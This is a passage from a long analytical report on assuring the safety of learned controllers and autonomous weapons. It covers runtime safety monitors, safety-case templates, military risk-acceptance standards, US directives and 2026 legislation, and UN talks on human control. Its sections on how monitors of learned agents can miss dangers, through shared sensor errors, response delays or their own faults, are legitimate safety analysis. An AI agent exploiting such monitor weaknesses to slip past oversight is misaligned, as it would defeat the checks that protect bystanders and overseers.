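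Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a simple monitor can prevent accidents that a complex controller would otherwise cause. However, it protects against hitting the ground, which is fixed and mapped, while bystanders are not on any map. It is also rarely needed, because trained pilots rarely fly at the ground. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. A safety function that failed on the other 2 percent of demands would only reach SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. That is still a great improvement when demands are rare, but at that failure rate a learned controller that needed the monitor to intervene once a day would have about seven accidents a year.

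### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so experimental software can fly it. Defense Daily's *AFMC Heralds Advanced Fighter Maneuver Testing of X-62A VISTA Drone* describes 12 flights in December 2022 in which AI agents performed advanced fighter manoeuvres. In September 2023, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI agent flew the X-62A in a practice dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* calls it the first dogfight between a human and an AI.

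Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch that disconnected the agent. MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter-jet rides, reports in *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* that they never needed it in over 60 flights, including head-on passes as close as 2,000 feet. This record is encouraging, but if one flight in 50 needed the switch, there would be about a 30 percent chance of 60 flights without needing it.

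DARPA reported that its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Certifying every version to aviation's level A would probably have taken far longer than the flights. Changing software this quickly is practical only if the safety argument depends mainly on the safeguards around the agent.

Tests have since become more like combat. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed news that the aircraft had evaded a simulated missile. According to Army Recognition, the Lockheed-built agent flew more than 100 test points after practising in simulation. In April, an agent used live infrared data to steer the aircraft towards other aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) counts 27 such intercepts over eight flights.

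In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes a parallel test of "enhanced safety rules" that prevent an agent from breaking operating limits set by its users. Such rules will matter more in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters the Air Force is developing that will take direction from crewed jets but have no safety pilot aboard. The X-62A's flights are better evidence for using a learned agent under close human supervision than for relying on an automatic monitor alone.

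### The Dstl safety-argument templates

A monitored system still needs a safety case. Dstl, the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, commissioned templates for one from the consultancy Adelard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the example of a learned sensor, such as a camera network that recognises objects. The top claim is that the sensor and its monitor together have a required safety property. Supporting claims cover the sensor's performance, the guards that detect trouble and the recovery actions that follow. Most of the difficult reasoning goes into justifying a further claim that these parts are sufficient together.

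The templates divide the guards into three types:

| Guard | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions match those the network can handle | A photocell detects that the light is too poor for a drone's camera |
| Health | Whether the network seems unsure or unstable | Software alters the image slightly and checks whether the network's answer changes |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds | A vehicle goes faster than the limit for bad weather |

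Recovery may mean correcting the course, slowing down, stopping temporarily or abandoning the task. The guards in the example use no machine learning because they need more assurance than the sensor, and conventional software is easier to verify.

The templates also record "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and suggest responses to each. For instance, a guard may be too slow, and the suggested response is to simplify it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to fix a network whose output changes sharply after a tiny change in input, which the guard may not detect if every output stays within bounds. The templates supply the structure of an argument, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

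### What the monitor needs in order to work

The monitor has to sense the danger in time. If someone steps out half a metre in front of the vehicle in the worked example, h drops at once to −0.5 metres, and no command can prevent a collision. The designer could make the vehicle slow down near every blind corner, or include a person's possible movement in h, much as the robot industry does when it calculates separation distance. But h is useless if the sensors miss the person, and how reliably they detect people is a separate problem.

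The monitor must also allow for its own response time. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to respond, and the learned controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that delay, the vehicle covers 0.44 metres and reaches 2.4 metres per second. It then needs another 1.44 metres to stop. To avoid a crash, the monitor must therefore intervene 1.88 metres from the obstacle, rather than the 1 metre that would be enough if it responded instantly.

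Finally, the monitor must not fail for the same reasons as the controller. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. But suppose both use the same camera, and a tenth of the dangerous commands occur because the camera cannot see the person. The monitor misses those too, so a dangerous command gets through about every 1,000 hours, and improving the monitor's software would make almost no difference.

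Separate sensors can miss the same objects, so adding more helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two cameras that each detect 85 percent of vehicles. If their errors are independent, together they miss about 2 percent of vehicles. If the second camera misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because rain affects both, together they miss 7.5 percent. Using different kinds of sensor and separate computers reduces these shared errors, but the developer still has to measure how many remain.

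A faulty monitor can also cause an accident. With bad navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added checks that block a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. While those checks are blocking recoveries, Auto GCAS can't protect the pilot from a real collision.

### False alarms

A monitor that reacts to weaker signs of danger misses fewer real ones but interrupts more often. Consider a delivery robot that meets 1,000 people a day, with one encounter a day that is dangerous unless the monitor intervenes. These settings are illustrative:

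| Setting | Dangerous encounters missed | Safe encounters interrupted | Missed dangers per year | Needless stops per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.1% | 5% | 0.4 | 50 |
| Middle | 1% | 1% | 4 | 10 |
| Relaxed | 10% | 0.1% | 37 | 1 |

Even at the middle setting, about ten of every 11 stops are needless, because safe encounters far outnumber dangerous ones. The sensitive setting is the safest if it is left in place, but an operator whose robot stops 50 times a day has a strong reason to change it. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

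How readily a monitor should intervene depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS, which has to avoid false alarms, with lift doors, which should reopen at any sign of a person because a needless delay does little harm. A slow robot on a pavement is more like the lift doors. For a drone above a crowd or a robot crossing a road, a needless intervention may put someone in danger, so the threshold also depends on whether a safe fallback action exists.

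## The military case for realistic testing and accepted risk

A delivery robot that stops for no reason only annoys its owner, but a gun that holds fire while a drone dives on a barracks may get soldiers killed. Military testers therefore want to test a weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible and record the remaining risk, rather than require proof that it is safe before anyone uses it. A named official then accepts or refuses that risk.

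The case for this approach is that no weapon is free of risk, and that people also die while a weapon is delayed. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base. A new automatic turret would prevent three-quarters of those deaths, but it would also kill a bystander by mistake about once every ten months. Another year of testing would halve the rate of bystander deaths. During that year, 18 soldiers would die whom the turret would have saved, and about one bystander would be spared. Afterwards, the improved turret would spare one more bystander roughly every 20 months, so it would take 28 years to make up for the net loss of life during the delay.

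The calculation counts every death equally, although the soldiers accepted a dangerous job and the bystanders did not. It also assumes that the commander already knows how often the turret kills by mistake, which is largely what testing is meant to find out. If the turret actually killed two bystanders a month, it would kill more people than it saved. The argument therefore supports testing quickly more strongly than it supports testing less.

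### Who may accept which risk

The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. Engineers using it list a system's hazards and grade the severity of the accident, or "mishap", that each could cause. A catastrophic mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap involves a permanent partial disability, or injuries that put three or more people in hospital. A marginal mishap makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one less than a day.

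The engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is over the life of one item. The two grades together give a risk level. The percentages below are example values from the standard's appendix.

| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
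| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme manager may accept medium and low risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official may accept high risks. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree. These approvals must come before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

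Aviation's severity table sets risk limits that a manufacturer may not exceed, but this matrix does not. A weapon with a one in ten chance of killing somebody by accident during its life can still enter service if a senior enough official signs to accept the risk. Supporters see this as honest because an army may need a dangerous weapon in war, and the signature shows who decided that it did.

The probability levels are also coarse. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range. In a fleet of 10,000 attack drones, a catastrophic hazard at the bottom of that range would probably never cause a death, while one at the top would cause about ten. The standard describes each level for a fleet as well as for a single item, but the executive who signs sees "serious" for both hazards.

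### Software that controls a weapon

Engineers can rarely estimate the probability of a software error, so the standard grades software by how much authority it has. It combines this grade with the severity of the possible mishap to give an index from 1 to 5, where software rated 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Index if the mishap is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
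| Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene in time | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard or a person to intervene | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with independent safeguards | 2 |
| Influential | Supplies safety-related information to a person who decides | 3 |
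| No safety impact | Has no part in any hazard | 5 |

At index 1, analysts must examine the requirements, architecture, design and code, and then run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may leave out the code, and at index 3 they may also leave out the design. If the developer skips any of the work required at index 1, the result is classed as a high risk under the standard.

A neural network that controls a gun's aim and trigger would fall under index 1. Analysts could read its code but could not match its weights to requirements. On a strict reading, the developer cannot finish the required work, so the network is a high risk that only the service's top acquisition official may accept. In practice, assessors would probably agree on substitutes such as data reviews and extra tests, and the risk level would depend on how generously they judged those substitutes.

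MIL-STD-882E is stricter than the civil method in at least one respect. When de Cacqueray and colleagues applied the aviation rules to a network that reports targets to an operator, the network was rated level E, meaning it had no safety effect. Under MIL-STD-882E, the same network would be influential software, and it would need index 3 work if attacking the wrong people counts as a catastrophic mishap.

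### Fuzes and a runaway gun

Military safety rules contain a few numerical limits. The best known is for fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive. MIL-STD-1316, the American fuze design standard, limits the failure rate of a fuze's safety system to one in a million before the arming sequence is deliberately started.

Designers meet this target with at least two independent locks, each opened by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, one lock might need the violent acceleration of firing and the other the shell's spin. Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times are enough if their failures are independent. The parts are simple, and engineers can list the ways they break. The target protects people who store, carry and load the shell, but it does not cover whether the shell hits the right building. The Pentagon's public rules set no comparable number for attacking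 the wrong person.

Purely mechanical failures can be deadly. On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun fired out of control into neighbouring troops, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. A military board of inquiry attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, reportedly a small broken pin. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and writers on killer robots still cite the accident.

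Given that finding, the accident is poor evidence about autonomy but better evidence for physical safeguards. A solid stop that keeps a gun from turning towards its own side works whether the cause is a faulty pin, a programming error or a neural network. A force cap on a robot arm works in much the same way.

### When a civilian death counts as a mishap

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage. This may include civilians killed by a weapon, depending on how they died.

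Suppose a targeting network misclassifies a bus as a military truck, and the resulting strike kills the passengers. Nobody meant to kill them, so in plain language this is a mishap. Now suppose a commander attacks an ammunition truck, expecting the blast to kill two passers-by, and judges the attack lawful because the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody aimed at the passers-by, but their deaths were foreseen, and military practice leaves such deaths to the law of war. In a third case, a turret correctly shoots down a drone and the wreckage kills somebody underneath. A safety engineer would call the wreckage a hazard, while a military lawyer might call the death incidental harm in a lawful engagement.

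The standard's definition of a mishap expressly includes environmental damage from planned events, but it has no equivalent clause for harm to people. Read literally, the definition covers a planned test that pollutes a river but may not cover a planned strike that kills two passers-by.

The law of war judges each attack by what the commander expected at the time, while safety engineering counts harm over all uses of a system, so the two need different evidence. A weapon could carry out 1,000 attacks, each of them lawful, without its safety file recording how many civilians it had killed. Commanders need that record too, because they cannot form a reasonable expectation of harm without knowing how often the weapon selects the wrong target or scatters fragments.

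Safety engineers could record all civilian harm as safety data and leave commanders and lawyers to decide whether it was lawful. This would address the fair objection that calling every civilian death a mishap would have safety engineers ruling on the conduct of a war.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once activated, as well as semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* traces the directive to 2012, when Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version.

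The directive openly accepts some risk. It requires developers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A developer therefore cannot meet the requirement with a weapon that never fires. The directive counts jamming, decoys, human error and unexpected battlefield situations as causes of failure, along with software bugs, so a developer cannot excuse an unintended engagement by blaming the enemy.

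Every covered system needs verification and validation to check whether engineers built the hardware and software correctly and whether the result suits its purpose. It then needs test and evaluation, including trials against an opponent who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. For AI, they must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. After a software change, further tests must show that critical safety features still work.

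The directive calls for "sufficient confidence", in proportion to the harm an unintended engagement could do, and assigns the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive itself sets no pass mark, so two testers could follow it faithfully and disagree about whether the same weapon had passed.

#### Limits on time and place

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get input from the operator before continuing.

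These limits reduce risk even when the targeting network does not improve. Suppose an attack drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target. If it searches an area with 200 civilian vehicles, it has about a 2 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a target. If the commander confines it to a stretch of road with 20, the chance falls to 0.2 percent. For the same reason, a civil drone can fly over farmland with less assurance than it would need over a town. This reasoning depends on knowing how many civilians are in the area and on the network making mistakes no more often there than in testing.

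#### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the officials must confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, that a realistic test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They must also confirm that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define. At the second review, they look for evidence from tests and training, and for a plan to monitor changes in how and where troops use the weapon.

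A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. If developers retrain the weapon's network every month, whoever interprets "substantially" largely determines how often it needs a new review.

Several groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as missiles and drones, when attacks come too fast or in too great a number.
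- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Exempt systems still have to meet the directive's testing requirements. The second exemption would cover many counter-drone turrets on military bases. It makes sense for a ship at sea, where there is usually nobody underneath, but less sense for a base beside a town, because the exemption depends on what the gun aims at and the fragments still fall on people. A turret protecting a city rather than an installation might not qualify.

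The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop noted that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict they are. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must report to Congress's defence committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

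### Britain's duty holders

British military safety also relies on named people accepting risk, but they have to answer a different question. The American matrix classifies a risk by size to determine who can accept it. In Britain, the person responsible must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the expense and effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. The argument for this must be set out in a safety case.

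On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. The people who signed it did not question the evidence. The British armed forces then made senior officers, known as duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life in the systems they operate.

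The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams to manage ethical and safety risks from design to disposal. It applies alongside the existing safety rules and the legal review of new weapons. The Dstl templates for monitored systems show what part of the evidence might look like, though their worked example is a learned sensor rather than a decision to fire. Like Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 sets no numerical limit for harm to bystanders.

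### The American rules in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, writes that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

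Lawfulness and safety are separate tests. A targeting network that is wrong one time in 50 may be lawful to use against ships in open water, and a commander may be entitled to try it elsewhere. Testers have to determine whether it works well enough there, because a contract clause cannot settle that.

President Trump signed the second order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for any learned system. The memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews afterwards, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing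 AI.

A week later Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed rewrite risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also argued that an ally that suffered such an accident might close its bases to American forces, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. If he is right, accident rates from peacetime trials will understate the danger.

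The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

#### The Senate's alternative

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the review process into law. Liang reports that the draft would require weapons to have ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Civil aviation has learned a great deal from such records, and the repository may be the draft's most useful provision for measuring how often these weapons go wrong.

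The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under that bill, each verification would last three years and would also cover "substantially similar" variants. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that covered systems work against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also allow a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. This comparison is easier to test than an absolute safety standard, but a bad weapon would pass if the supervised alternatives were worse.

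The Coons-Reed bill is looser than the directive in one way. Its testing duties apply only to systems covered by its general policy, and that policy exempts supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review but still requires developers to test them. Counter-drone guns are among the autonomous weapons most likely to fire near civilians, so it would be strange to relax the rules for them, although other Pentagon testing policies would still apply.

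The House passed a sparer version on 22 July. According to Liang, the House committee's text would require the Pentagon to update its directive but let it decide most of the details. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) covers regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for some programmes, but has no section on reviewing autonomous weapons. Because the Coons-Reed framework would amend acquisition law, its absence from that title does not show that negotiators dropped it.

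#### Who would do the testing

The Senate draft would give more work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that the administration wants to shrink. The office reports on whether weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops, and is independent of the programmes that build them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, to 46 people. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

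The rest of the system has gaps too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports GAO's finding that, below the level of department-wide policy, the armed services' test policies generally did not reflect leading practices. A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined the office responsible for the military's responsible use of AI. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, only three of the office's ten authorised posts were filled in February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible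 AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, adds that AI weapons projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

An understaffed policy office weakens the argument for accepted risk, because the official who signs off on the risk needs somebody outside the programme to check that it is stated correctly. Understaffing does not show that a particular weapon is unsafe, and it may matter little if a programme has good testers of its own.

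The Pentagon is also building organisations to buy and field autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes its aim as fixing an acquisition system that lags behind technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the planners' memo of 30 November, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation. The mission statement quoted from that memo mentions rapid building, scale and cost, but not testing.

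### Are safety thresholds slipping?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks military AI is not being held to limits that older technologies had to meet. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West trace modern risk thresholds to Cold War work on nuclear systems, which set how much risk society would accept from defence and other safety-critical equipment. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They say democratic institutions should decide how much loss of life is acceptable, but private companies have been taking over those decisions.

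The administration generally answers that speed and assurance are compatible. NSPM-11 requires testing, keeps commanders accountable, and presents AI as a way to make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Officials also cite the threat from drones. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson says that this threat is moving fast and that the task force set up to counter it will not tolerate slow bureaucracy.

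Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is well supported on methods. A general-purpose AI model scored on benchmarks has not been through anything like the index 1 work in MIL-STD-882E. Their criticism is harder to prove on thresholds, because the American matrix has never capped risk and only sets the rank of the person who must accept it. An official can therefore accept much more risk without breaking or changing any rule. The best evidence either way would be the signed risk acceptances for AI weapons and what happened after troops began using them. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the acceptances, and the Senate's incident repository would collect the information on what happened in use.

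The two sides may also exaggerate how much speed and testing conflict. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That is mostly true of a turret that mistakes friendly drones for hostile ones, because the army using it suffers from the error and wants it fixed. The army has less reason of its own to look for the fault when a turret hits its target and the wreckage falls on a street.

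## The case for human control and for prohibitions

An official accepts a weapon's risk before the weapon enters service, without knowing who will be near the target on a particular day. Many campaigners and lawyers want a person to judge each use of force as it happens. Many of them also want to outlaw weapons whose effects nobody can predict or explain. A weapon could meet either demand without meeting the other, for example if a person approved every shot but nobody could predict the weapon's effects.

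### Why a person should judge

Supporters of human control argue first that the law of war requires judgments that depend on context. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, spare people who surrender or are wounded, and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A man digging beside a road, for example, may be burying a mine or clearing a drain. Supporters argue that a person can notice that a situation is strange and wait, whereas a classifier returns whichever label fits best.

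The second argument is about responsibility. A court can try a person who orders an unlawful attack. With a fully autonomous weapon, the commander may not have foreseen the attack and the programmer did not intend it, so there may be nobody to convict. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official answers that responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. That formally assigns responsibility, but criminal courts usually require proof that the accused intended the harm or knowingly risked it, which is hard to show if the commander had a favorable test report.

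The third argument is that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", as an expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) puts it. No test result could answer this objection, even one showing that machines make fewer mistakes than people, but it doesn't apply to a turret that shoots only at drones.

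The argument from context is the easiest to challenge with evidence, because it assumes that the person has enough time and information to judge. Someone who approves a target every few seconds based on a label on a screen can consider little of the context.

### Two standards and one drone swarm

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group says such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with the ability to intervene, and someone accountable for the result. No treaty defines the phrase, and its supporters disagree about whether a person must approve every strike or tight limits set in advance are enough.

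The United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require constant control. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how troops use the weapon.

US policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop, since the directive lets officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with that provision. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it does not specify what that judgment would involve.

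The same attack can meet one standard and fail the other. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres away, so the formation may now be spread over about 314 square kilometres. Suppose one tank has stopped beside a farmhouse where a family is sheltering, and the swarm has lost its radio link.

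Under the American standard, the swarm may attack if officials approved it as an autonomous weapon and the commander's time limit and search area cover that tank. The commander used judgment in choosing the target, the area and the weapon, and had to consider the civilians likely to be there. It is less clear whether a semi-autonomous swarm may attack. Just Security points out that the directive does not settle whether scattered tanks are still the group the operator selected.

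Under a strict reading of meaningful human control, the swarm is not allowed to attack, because nobody has judged whether to strike a tank beside a farmhouse. The commander considered only an attack on a column of tanks. The swarm must send back a picture and wait for approval, and if it has no radio link, it must break off the attack.

The tank then escapes, and the enemy learns that jamming the radio defeats the swarm. This is the strongest military objection to the strict reading. Russia has already fielded a drone, the V2U, that works without a radio link and can reportedly choose its own targets.

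### The ICRC's proposed prohibitions and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes two tiers, banning the worst and restricting the rest. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the legal wording. Together they would:

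- ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that echoes the landmine treaty;
- restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles;
- limit the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

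The restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, excludes targets whose status can change. A civilian bus, for example, is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying children by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants the ban on targeting people because it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

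These rules would allow a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. They might allow the swarm to hunt tanks, but probably not across 314 square kilometres of farmland. The ICRC's position is therefore easier for an army to accept than a rule that a person must approve every shot.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is directly linked to certification, because a certificate is useful only if evidence gathered before a weapon is used supports a prediction of how it will behave in use. If nobody can foresee its behaviour, an authority has nothing to certify. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, or one that troops take somewhere unlike any test site.

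This argument is less persuasive for a network with fixed weights in familiar conditions. A commander may know that the network mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 without knowing which one or why. Gunners similarly know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land. By contrast, engineers fully understand how a landmine works, but nobody knows who will step on it.

Requiring predictable effects is different from requiring an explainable mechanism. The ICRC's proposed ban concerns effects. The draft UN text it was commenting on also required weapons to be explainable, which could exclude many neural networks however well they performed. A network that always gives the same output for the same input can still fail badly on an input that nobody tried, so randomness is not the main problem, although the ICRC's June paper particularly blames "non-deterministic AI".

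### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that already bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision.

On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. Personnel may choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but a machine that itself chooses among a class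 of targets counts as autonomous, as would a swarm told to find any tank within 10 kilometres.

The report also calls for human judgment and control, but governments read those words differently. Turkey stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The July draft included neither a ban on targeting people nor a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked for both. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

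In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. States had the chance to start them at the review conference in November. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. Russia had also argued in September that such weapons could reduce harm in war.

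The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

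The Swiss have a point, since the group's previous task was only to draft elements of an instrument. But a binding protocol before late 2028 is now very unlikely, and the states that resisted one this year can do so again. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and some of the main developers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a similar one.

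### Cummings's alternative: certify the weapon

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the campaign for meaningful human control focuses on the wrong moment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

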